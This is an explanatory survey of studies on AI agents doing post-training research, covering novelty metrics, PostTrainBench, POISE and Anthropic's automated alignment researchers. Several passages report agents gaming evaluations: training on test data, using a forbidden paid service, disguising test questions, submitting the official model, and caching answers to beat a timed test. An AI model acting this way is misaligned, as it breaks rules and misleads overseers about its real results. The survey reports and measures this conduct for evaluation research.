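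Within a few turns, one agent proposed sampling several answers to each question and comparing each answer's reward with the rest of the group. This is GRPO under another name, and the agent's first run with it scored 66.0%. The agent then noticed that with four answers per question, many groups were all right or all wrong, so the model learned nothing from them. It raised the group size to eight. If the model had a 62% chance of answering each question correctly, this would cut the share of such groups from 17% (0.62⁴ + 0.38⁴) to 2%. To free memory for the larger groups, the agent moved a reference copy of the model off the graphics processor. After further rounds of training, the score reached 76.0%.

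bigsnarfdude concedes that Claude's training data almost certainly included the GRPO paper, and that telling an agent to derive a method doesn't remove the method from its weights. The blogger also argues that the repairs went beyond retrieval, because the agent made them in response to its own failed experiments. That is partly right. The memory fix did answer a problem on one particular machine. But groups with equal rewards are a well-known weakness of GRPO, so the agent may have remembered that diagnosis too. The list of failures also gave a lot away. It ruled out the second network and named high variance as the remaining difficulty, and GRPO is the best-known answer to that pair of complaints.

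As a cleaner test, the blogger plans to remove known mathematical proofs, have agents find them again, and check the results with a program. The program can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the agent had never seen it.

### Distance between designs

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how close agents' methods are to human ones. For each of six machine learning tasks, they collected between 24 and 81 human methods. Language models, corrected by human experts, then divided the methods into modules, the points at which a designer has to make a choice. A method's coordinates are its choices at all the modules, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules where they differ:

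d(m, h) = Σ_v 1[ x_v(m) ≠ x_v(h) ]

Here x_v(m) is method m's choice at module v, and each term is 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. The score for an agent's method is its distance to the nearest human method.

Their tasks didn't include post-training, but SDPO and its predecessors make a convenient example. The table divides them into four modules. In context distillation, a 2022 technique from Snell and colleagues, only the teacher model receives extra text.

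| Method | Who writes the answers | Who scores them | Extra text for the scorer | Unit of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The student | An automatic checker | No | Whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A stronger model | No | Token |
| Context distillation | The teacher | The same model | Yes | Token |
| SDPO | The student | The same model | Yes | Token |

SDPO differs from GRPO in three modules, from on-policy distillation in two, and from context distillation in one. Its distance to earlier work is the smallest of these differences, 1. This distance depends on how finely the experts divide the choices. It would be 2 if they counted feedback on an answer separately from other kinds of extra text.

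Yang and colleagues ran six agents on each task twice, once with access to the human papers and once without. In each run, the agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions. Of the solutions, 45.3% had the same coordinates in the design space as a human method, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in a single module. Another 23 solutions (3.2%) didn't fit into the design space, and none of them ranked in the top quarter for its task. In 10 of the 72 combinations of agent, task and access to papers, the agent matched or beat the best human result. Eight of those ten were on one task, classifying the emotions in short texts. In all ten, the agent's best solution combined the predictions of several models, a standard way to gain accuracy.

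Methods that differed more from human designs sometimes performed well. On a weather-forecasting task, the best agent method differed from the most similar human method in three modules and beat the human record. With GPT-5.5, the research scaffold MLEvolve produced methods at a distance of three or more from human designs 57% of the time, while OpenAI's Codex stayed much closer to them using the same model. MLEvolve had the worst average rank of the six agents.

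A distance of zero shows that two designs match, but not that the agent remembered the human one. It could have reached the same design by reasoning, especially if the design is obvious. The measure can also understate originality, because a module counts as one difference whether the agent filled it with a standard alternative or with something nobody had tried. A new loss function in an otherwise ordinary method would have a distance of 1. Yang and colleagues partly correct for this by counting unfamiliar choices separately, which made up 4.7% of the choices in solutions that fit the design space.

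### Scoring gain and novelty separately

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, give each solution two scores. Performance gain is the solution's result minus the best known human result:

G(s) = V(s) − V*_known

Novelty is the solution's difference from the most similar known solution:

N(s) = C(s) · min_h D(s, h)

C(s) is 1 for a valid submission and 0 otherwise, so an invalid submission gets no credit for being unusual. To find D, one AI system summarizes the strategy behind each solution, and GPT-5 then rates from 0 to 4 how much two strategies differ on each of six criteria. The average rating is multiplied by 25 to give a score from 0 to 100. For example, ratings of 3, 2, 4, 1, 2 and 3 average 2.5, which gives a score of 62.5.

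Scoring gain and novelty separately distinguishes cases that a single score would merge. A solution with high gain and low novelty is probably a refinement of a known method. One with high novelty and a gain near zero achieves the same result in a different way, which Zhang and colleagues also count as innovation. They treat a solution that is very novel but much worse than existing ones as a failed exploration.

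One benchmark draws 18 tasks from competitions and classic optimization problems. Three agent scaffolds, all using DeepSeek-V3.1, attempted ten of them, and most of the results were failed explorations. No agent beat the best human solution on any task, and on two tasks none produced a valid submission. Average novelty ranged from 47 to 57. The highest novelty score, 83, went to a solution for classifying images of cells whose performance score was close to zero, compared with 99.8 for the best human entry. One of the least novel solutions, at 25, came within 0.3% of the best known result on a circle-packing problem.

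A program that barely works can easily differ from everything people have submitted, so novelty means little without a gain in performance. Novelty scores based on the distance to the nearest known solution also tend to run high because the list of known solutions is incomplete, and adding a solution can only lower that distance or leave it unchanged. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* that *InnoGym* has one to seven reference solutions per task. They used 877 to 3,747 public solutions for each of ten data science competitions.

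Even with that many references, Bhushan and colleagues found that agents strayed further from earlier human solutions than medal-winning humans did, while scoring lower. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that agents mostly copy human designs, because Yang and colleagues compared agents with research papers, while Bhushan and colleagues compared them with what people had posted about one competition. An agent that used a technique it remembered from a paper would look original in the second comparison if nobody had posted that technique. Bhushan and colleagues also compare each attempt with the agent's earlier attempts in the same run, but a remembered method counts as new the first time the agent tries it.

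### Reading the winning solutions

*Beyond Final Scores*, a study of seven models on 36 long tasks, relied on reading the solutions instead of measuring distances. Claude Opus 4.8 received each agent's code changes, the history of those changes and the agent's experiment journal, and sorted the best of every three runs into eight categories. The researchers then checked every solution it had labeled novel.

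The largest category, 44% of the 252 solutions, stacked several established techniques on a standard approach. Another 16 solutions exploited a loophole in the evaluation, and only three survived the check as novel. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up the calculation of a cryptographic fingerprint. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. No honest human solution resembles that, so combining novelty and gain scores could rate such a trick as a breakthrough if the validity check missed it. Because loopholes were five times as common as new ideas, evaluators should first suspect a loophole when an unusual solution shows a large gain.

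The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the two highest-scoring models. Kimi, for example, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving and shifting the previous frame to match. All three solutions used familiar components in a way that the standard approaches to the task didn't suggest.

The number of novel solutions may be higher than three. The researchers checked only the solutions that Opus classified as novel, so they would have missed any that it wrongly classified as known techniques. They also looked only at each model's best run on a task, and an original idea may well score lower than a polished standard one. Only seven of the 36 tasks involved developing models, and the rest involved faster software, code for graphics processors, and puzzles.

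### Whether a fresh copy can get there without experiments

The Discovery Certification Protocol tests a claimed discovery by trying to reproduce it without the research behind it. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), evaluators first fix the model, budget, starting information and scoring rules. After the agent finishes, they check on hidden data whether its result beats the baseline by a useful margin. They then start fresh copies of the same model as challengers, with the same starting information and any web pages the first agent had read. The challengers don't see the first agent's experiments and get no measurements of their own. If any challenger comes within a small tolerance of the original score, by any method, the claim fails.

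The logic is appealing because the challengers are copies of the original agent and have the same memory. If the original could have written down the result from memory, or by combining known parts without experiments, some of the copies should be able to do so too.

One audit used measurements of yacht hulls and a program that predicts a hull's resistance in the water. The program had four on-off settings, which makes 16 versions. The agent knew how well two versions performed, could measure eight more, and had to predict the other six. Its completed table scored 0.768 for how well it captured the effect of each setting. With only the eight measurements and no predictions, the table would have scored about 0.30. The challengers needed 0.718 to refute the claim, and the best of 96 scored 0.464.

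Zero recoveries therefore count in the agent's favor. If each challenger had a chance p of recovering the result, all 96 would fail with probability (1 − p)^96. Setting this to 1% gives

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 0.0468

In each of four audits by Ning and colleagues, all 96 challengers, which were fresh copies of the agent, failed. The evaluators can therefore be 99% confident that a fresh copy would succeed less than 4.68% of the time. A rare success is still possible, since 96 challengers would all fail 38% of the time even if each had a 1% chance of succeeding. A fifth claim, about choosing items to fit within several limits, failed when a challenger scored 0.9363, above the original agent's 0.9349.

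A pass shows that the agent needed its experiments, which is weaker than showing that it invented something. Nobody can know how well a particular program will perform without running it, so an agent that tried twenty learning rates and kept the best could also pass. Ning and colleagues treat who had an idea first as a separate scholarly question. Even the GRPO experiment could pass, because challengers might all write down GRPO from memory and still fall short of 76% without trials to find the right group size and settings.

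Evaluators would learn more by also reading what the challengers propose. If an agent ever matches SDPO, they could ask 96 copies of it to propose a method without running any experiments, and count how many describe a model that re-scores its own answers after seeing feedback. A high count would mean that the idea was already in the agent's existing knowledge or easy to derive from it. Training once with each proposal would take 2,304 GPU-hours (96 runs at 24 GPU-hours each), less than the budget of one InnovationEval attempt.

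### Safeguards and how they fail

Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 for ResearchGym because a late publication date keeps a paper out of the training data, but a model may still have seen the paper's ideas elsewhere. A model could have combined GRPO with the 2025 paper on self-distillation in grid worlds without seeing SDPO. Such recombination is allowed, but it would make the task easier than the date suggests. Stated knowledge cutoffs are also approximate, since developers may add newer material late in training.

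**Cutting off the internet** still leaves the agent with its memory and the files on its machine. A software library released after the target paper may contain the method. Removing access may also make less difference than expected for some agents. Yang and colleagues let five of their agents use the internet freely, but an agent searched for existing methods for its task in only 2 of 60 cases. When the researchers supplied the papers, the agents opened 5.4% of them.

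**Reading the transcripts** can prove that an agent used a known method, but cannot prove that it didn't. GPT-6 Astra's search for "SDPO" showed that it was drawing on a known method. The transcript of the agent that arrived at GRPO reads like a derivation, but a model that can recall a method can produce the same steps as one that is working it out, and it may not be able to distinguish the two.

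**Probes for memorized details** are questions, put to the model outside the task, about facts it couldn't guess. For SDPO, these might be the rate at which the teacher changes or the exact score on LiveCodeBench. A correct answer is good evidence that the model has seen the paper or a description of it. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model could remember SDPO's central idea, which fits in one sentence, and forget every number. A model can also know a method without using it, as Fable 5.1 did when it gave up on SDPO.

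These safeguards work better against a model that has memorized a paper in detail than against one that has absorbed only the gist. But an agent with 3,000 GPU-hours needs the gist most, since it can find many of the details by experiment.

### A fair standard

Researchers recombine known parts too, as SDPO's distance of 1 shows. Whether agents are more imitative than people depends on how far human methods usually are from earlier ones, which Yang and colleagues don't report. They could calculate this by measuring the distance from each of their 327 human entries to the nearest earlier entry. The agents' 45.3% at distance zero would be ordinary if the human figure were 40%, but would show much more imitation if it were only 5%. The human figure is probably well above zero, because the coordinates ignore small differences in code and settings, which are often all that separates two papers.

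A solution isn't better just because it differs more from existing ones. In the study by Bhushan and colleagues, the medal winners stayed closer to existing solutions than the agents did and got better results, so a test that rewarded only originality would have ranked the winners lower.

The cleanest comparison would give people and agents the same problem and apply the same novelty measure to both. Chen and colleagues came close by having 28 experienced researchers spend up to eight hours each developing post-training methods to reduce failures such as deception. The best agent methods did better on the same benchmarks. This shows which methods worked better under those conditions, but finding out which were more original would still require placing both sets in one design space.

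Until then, it seems fair to judge agents roughly as reviewers judge people, by whether the combination is unpublished, whether the gain survives a rerun against a strong baseline, and whether the write-up credits its sources. In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol could have borrowed from earlier methods and still met this standard if it had added something of its own, produced a larger gain and said where its ideas came from. A stricter rule requiring entirely new components would also disqualify SDPO and all three solutions that *Beyond Final Scores* counts as novel.

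## Tests that let agents raise a post-training score by any means

When agents can raise the score by any means, known recipes are enough, so they don't need to invent a method. They do much better on these tests than on rediscovery tests, and in one experiment they beat experienced researchers.

One reason is that large gains are easy to see. Suppose repeated runs of the same code have a standard deviation of σ points, and a change raises the score by Δ points. To put the measured difference two standard errors above zero, an agent has to run the old and new versions about

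n = 8σ² / Δ²

times each. With σ = 0.8, the figure for GRPO in the SDPO paper, a one-point gain takes about five runs of each version, while a ten-point gain shows up in the first. An agent that starts from an untrained model is looking for gains of tens of points, so almost every run teaches it something. Against a well-tuned baseline, it may spend most of its budget on differences it can't distinguish from luck.

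### PostTrainBench in March 2026

Rank and colleagues paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven target benchmarks, for 28 tasks. For each task, the agent has ten hours on one Nvidia H100, internet access, and a script that scores its model on the target benchmark. It has to write its own training code and find its own data.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. Before this training, the model solved none of the first 20 problems. The agent found a public data set, wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test, and began training on 203,000 examples. That would have taken about 15 hours, and the training timed out after almost six. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%, then trained on 30,000 and finished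 at 37.3%. It succeeded because it found suitable data and recovered from a bad estimate of the training time, and it used no new method.

The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their developers averaged 51.1%, so Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by 1/(official score − untrained score), so closing the whole gap on any benchmark adds the same amount to the average. The table breaks down these results and adds the scores of untrained models given a few worked examples in the prompt.

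| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Opus 4.6 | Official version | Gap closed by Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
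| Competition math (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

The GPQA row shows that an agent can close most of the gap while the models still score about as well as random guessing. Guessing scores 25% on GPQA's multiple-choice questions. The untrained models scored 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required format, and the agent closed 61% of the gap by raising them to about 25%.

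With examples in the prompt, the untrained models averaged 18.1%, only 5.1 points less than Opus 4.6 achieved with training. Function calling accounts for more than all of that lead, contributing 5.5 points, so on the other six benchmarks together, up to ten hours of training did slightly worse than a few examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought going well beyond that would probably take distillation from stronger models, reinforcement learning or new methods.

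Function calling also produced the agents' best-known win. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's official version scores 67%. The agent could sacrifice every other ability to raise this one score, but Google wanted a model that could do many things. In other runs, the same agent trained models on BFCL's evaluation questions, which are in a part of the public data set labeled "train". Trusting the 89% therefore depends on how reliable the check for such leaks is.

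Codex Max also once generated training data through a paid service, hours after noting that the rules forbade it. Other agents disguised test questions as new training examples, and one that couldn't train a working model submitted the official model instead. An automated judge reviewed the code from each run, and flagged runs received the untrained model's score. It flagged Opus 4.6 most often, 12 times in 84 runs. This penalty is mild, because an agent whose honest attempts have all failed would get roughly that score anyway and loses nothing by cheating.

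### Higher scores from better habits

By the conference version of Rank and colleagues' paper, also from 2026, the best agent had reached 27.9%. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on version 1.1 of the benchmark. In these tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4%, GLM-5.2 29.5% and GPT-5.5 27.8%. GPT-5.5 has 27.2% on the official leaderboard, so the two set-ups seem comparable, although Gao and colleagues downloaded useful data sets in advance and gave the agents written guidance on how to organize the work. If the averages for untrained and official models haven't changed since March, DeepSeek closed about two-thirds of the gap between them.

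Gao and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to do post-training. They collected records of frontier models working on 281 other post-training tasks and kept 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes and improved the model being trained. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1% to 30.0%, above GPT-5.5's.

The mistakes they screened out were mundane. An agent might misconfigure the token that ends an answer, so that the trained model never stops writing. It might try one recipe after another without looking at which questions the model got wrong, or submit its final model in the wrong format. Training on a few hundred sessions can teach a model to avoid errors like these, but is unlikely to teach it to invent training methods. This training more than doubled the score, which suggests that PostTrainBench mostly measures competent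 routine work.

### Agents that set up reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning was the main method of every agent that Rank and colleagues studied. Only Claude agents used GRPO, always after a first round of fine-tuning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. In *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether agents could build the reinforcement learning themselves. Their six tasks range from training with fixed, rule-based rewards to online reinforcement learning, in which the model acts in an environment and learns from the results.

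The biggest success came on ALFWorld, a text game in which a model carries out household chores. One agent raised the model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by fine-tuning it on examples and then applying GRPO while it played. The fine-tuning matters because, with a 6% chance of success on each chore, about 61% of GRPO's groups of eight attempts would contain no success to learn from.

ALFWorld was the only task where online reinforcement learning gave the best final result, and supervised training dominated the rest. On DeepSearchQA, a search task, the agents' gain of 2.75 points was within the noise. Results also depended heavily on the agent's language model. In one scaffold, switching models changed the improvement on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 points.

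The agents' preference for fine-tuning is sensible on a fixed budget because fine-tuning usually works the first time, while reinforcement learning has more parts that can fail and takes longer to show a gain. But an agent that always chooses fine-tuning will get little practice at the kind of work that produced SDPO.

### An automated search for a better GRPO

*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes POISE, a system that comes closer to InnovationEval's task. POISE starts from GRPO and searches for a better training algorithm. In each round, Gemini 3 Pro takes an earlier algorithm, reads its results along with notes on previous attempts and some of the literature, and proposes several changes. The system implements the most promising proposal, checks that the code matches it, and trains the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 5,000 math problems. It then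 tests the model on six math benchmarks, and Gemini writes down why the change seems to have helped or hurt so that later rounds can use the explanation.

POISE tested 63 variants. The best raised the weighted average from GRPO's 47.8 to 52.5. It descended from a variant that scored 44.2, so a search that kept only algorithms better than GRPO would have missed it. In 11 of the 21 rounds that Xia and colleagues could compare, the selected parent with the highest score did not produce the best descendant.

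The gain is less certain than it looks. Most of it comes from the 2025 AIME, where the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. That is a difference of five problems out of 30, and it adds 3.3 points to the average. The search also picked the best variant using the same average that the paper reports. If all 63 variants were no better than GRPO and their scores had a standard deviation of two points, the best would still be expected to beat GRPO by about 4.7 points by chance.

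The explanation of the winning algorithm also needs care. An important step towards it was "analytic-variance scaling", which divides each advantage by

σ = √( mean(R²) − mean(R)² )

where R stands for the rewards in a group. This is the ordinary standard deviation, which the paper's GRPO baseline already uses apart from a small constant. The previous variant had scaled rewards across a whole batch, so the new rule mostly reversed that change. Any gain over GRPO at this step probably came from the changes that accompanied it: a lower limit on σ, a stricter penalty for badly formatted answers and a weaker push to keep answers varied. Xia and colleagues do say that the result reflects several coordinated changes and not the scaling alone.

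The final step, validity masking, is a more substantive change. Suppose a malformed answer gets a reward of −1 and a well-formatted wrong answer gets 0. In a group with four of each, the average is −0.5, so GRPO would give the wrong answers a positive advantage because they are above average. Validity masking averages only the rewards of well-formatted answers, so the wrong ones get an advantage of zero.

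People chose GRPO as the starting point, fixed the data, learning rate and group size, wrote the rule for selecting parents, and limited changes to a shared code interface. The language model decided what to change in the algorithm and interpreted the results. That is a substantial part of the research, but in InnovationEval the agents also had to decide how to run the whole project.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

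*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) provides the best evidence that agents can already do useful post-training research. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behavior in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), revealing private information and complying with harmful requests hidden in role-play.

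For each failure, four agents first wrote a shared literature survey. Five others then had up to 48 hours to propose methods, train the model for about 30 minutes at a time, and post their code and results to a common forum. Each session started fresh except for a file of notes on what the agent had already tried.

The evaluators scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could not use test questions. They also could not generate training data with a larger model, which kept them from copying Claude's behavior into the smaller one.

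Each agent also had to write a short paper before training, describing its method and data and citing at least five references. The agent couldn't change the paper after the results came in, and an automated monitor rejected code that didn't match it. Writing the paper in advance makes borrowed ideas easier to recognize, but it doesn't ensure that the method is original.

The methods worked on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the best ones closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. An AI auditor also made up new scenarios and tried to provoke the bad behavior over several turns, and the trained models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. These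 checks make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to satisfy the original benchmarks.

The capability check was less strict and could miss a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Some of the safety gains may therefore have come with a real loss of capability, but measuring it would take larger tests.

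An automated review found that agents tried to cheat here too, but only in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of those runs, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score, as both agents had done in InnovationEval. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best involved cheating.

### The comparison with human researchers

For the human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had published on the failure they addressed and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal. Chen and colleagues implemented the proposals and ran training three times with each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

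On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. The best human proposal came much closer to the agents' results, and Anthropic says Claude's best method performed 20% better than it.

The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, however, and this is a large handicap. Suppose a human proposal has a 20% chance of working well and an agent's has only 2%. The chance that at least one of n agent methods works is

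1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

This passes 20% at the 12th attempt and reaches 95% at the 150th, roughly the number of methods the agents had scored. The agents could therefore win even if their typical idea were much worse than a human's. Taking the best of about 150 noisy scores also inflates their result somewhat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

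Agents would keep the advantage of cheap feedback in practice, though. Chen and colleagues estimated that running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors, and paid the researchers $150 an hour. A person who could iterate would probably do much better than these 28 did, but few people would want to run 150 half-hour experiments in two days.

Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. Chen and colleagues launched 30 runs that each began with one of the human proposals and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. All the agents had read the human literature first and could abandon any proposal they were given after a fair trial, so the results suggest only that one more person's idea adds little when published methods are plentiful and an agent can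 test them quickly.

Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own models. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Results on small models don't always transfer like this. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, according to gentic.news, a method that did very well on small models gave no significant improvement on a production model.

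### How this differs from matching SDPO

These agents' success is consistent with the failures in InnovationEval because these agents had a much weaker baseline to beat. Chen and colleagues chose target models with plenty of room for improvement and measured progress from the untrained model. A published method that worked as expected could score well, while in InnovationEval the same method might already be part of the baseline. In AI4AI-Bench, agents similarly made large gains where the original algorithm was weak and almost none for on-policy distillation.

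Access to the literature made an even bigger difference. In a test with single runs, removing the literature review lowered the share of the gap closed on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. On power-seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model to favor the better of two answers.

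In one survey entry, an agent working on sycophancy described a method in which a copy of the original model sees a neutral question, while the model in training sees the same question with pressure from the user. The model in training writes an answer, and training then moves its token probabilities towards those of the copy. This closely resembles SDPO, with a neutral prompt in place of feedback. The agent had found the idea in papers from 2025 and 2026 and adapted it to a new problem, whereas the agents in InnovationEval couldn't look up such papers.

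The amount of compute doesn't explain the difference. About 150 half-hour training runs take 75 GPU-hours, which is one-fortieth of an InnovationEval budget. That budget is enough for a similar number of much longer runs.

The agents can produce methods that are more original when the evaluators ask for originality. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a language model rated as sufficiently new. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking, above the human averages of 36 and 41. The new winning methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in the auditor's conversations they did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. The novelty scores are another model's ratings of how unusual the methods are, so they are weak evidence of invention.

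A more direct test would give the agents the best published method for each failure as their baseline and ask them to beat it. They could keep their forum, quick experiments and survey of older work. If they still made large gains that held up on the unseen benchmarks, that would be much stronger evidence that they can improve on human methods than a comparison with untested proposals.

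## Open-ended research graded by experts, and reports from AI companies

Most of the tests so far produce a score that a program can calculate. Researchers often have to work without such a score, for example when deciding whether a negative result means anything or a paper is finished. In two studies from 2026, the scientists who had posed the research questions set the standard instead. AI companies have also reported how much their models speed up their own research, but outsiders can check very little of this.

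### Questions from two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public. The papers' own authors then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human team without seeing its paper. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data.

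The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, GPU credits and full web access. During that time, it could get feedback from outside AI reviewing tools and from a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished PDF.

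The persona paper got a 2 and the table paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen objected that the agent that wrote the table paper had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal could work.

Weak engineering and a lack of initial ideas don't explain these grades. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. Training a model on harmful answers to narrow questions can make it misbehave much more widely, but the persona agent found that training only on the style of such answers did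 not, a result that interested its reviewer.

The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas failed. Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to identify five weaknesses in how the agents worked. The first was poor judgment about what a publishable result requires. The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small synthetic or hand-picked data sets and dropped them when the results were bad. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

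The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They didn't backtrack either. The table agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, decided to argue that no such detector could exist, and kept to that plan for the remaining 110 hours.

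The agents were also poorly aware of their resources and tended to lose track of instructions. Both left more than half of their language-model budget unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, although the limit was nine.

Besides lacking an idea or being unable to implement it, an agent can fail by misinterpreting its experiments. These agents had reasonable ideas and could write the code, but they couldn't tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good one. An agent that came up with SDPO and tried it first on a very small model could make the same mistake.

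Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Such biases could change a borderline grade, but probably wouldn't lower an acceptable paper's grade to a 1. However, the design pushed the agents towards weak papers, because it required a paper and gave them no way to report that they had failed.

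### Would a better scaffold help?

Two-thirds of the surveyed collaborators thought that the scaffold might explain a failed run. A reader commenting on Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay about the study, explained that keeping to a budget, calling in a critic and deciding when work is good enough depend on both the model and the software around it. OpenClaw also had a bug that crashed sessions. Kirgis and colleagues had to reset the table agent 14 times and the persona agent five times, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context with each reset.

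To check, they repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and added a loop to restart the agent whenever it stopped early. Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours still available, leaving only a few hundred dollars of it for writing the paper. It found a real data set with the kind of change the detector was meant to catch, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution.

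This weakens the objection but doesn't fully answer it, because Kirgis and colleagues spent less time refining the second scaffold than the first. They had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold after the pilot runs, and it rewrote rules throughout based on a single run. Training may help more than rewriting instructions. Faraday, the agent that Inherent trained to direct a coding assistant, got better at this kind of supervision while the assistant stayed the same.

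The study left out Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, the company had deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, they may have lowered Fable 5's result there. But they can't have been very severe for every kind of research, because Fable 5 beat every other model in Prime Intellect's offline speedrun.

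### Fifteen questions from working scientists

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested more questions and more models. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. They also listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition.

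The agents received the direction, the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, so this mainly tested whether they could carry out somebody else's idea. They also had web access, no time limit and up to five more rounds to review and improve their work. About half of the questions had no single score to improve. One asked how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

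A paper had to be honest, complete and good enough scientifically. The table shows the results for the six agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its last two columns give the average share of individual conditions they met.

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity check | Integrity conditions met | Research conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
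| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% | 60.2% |

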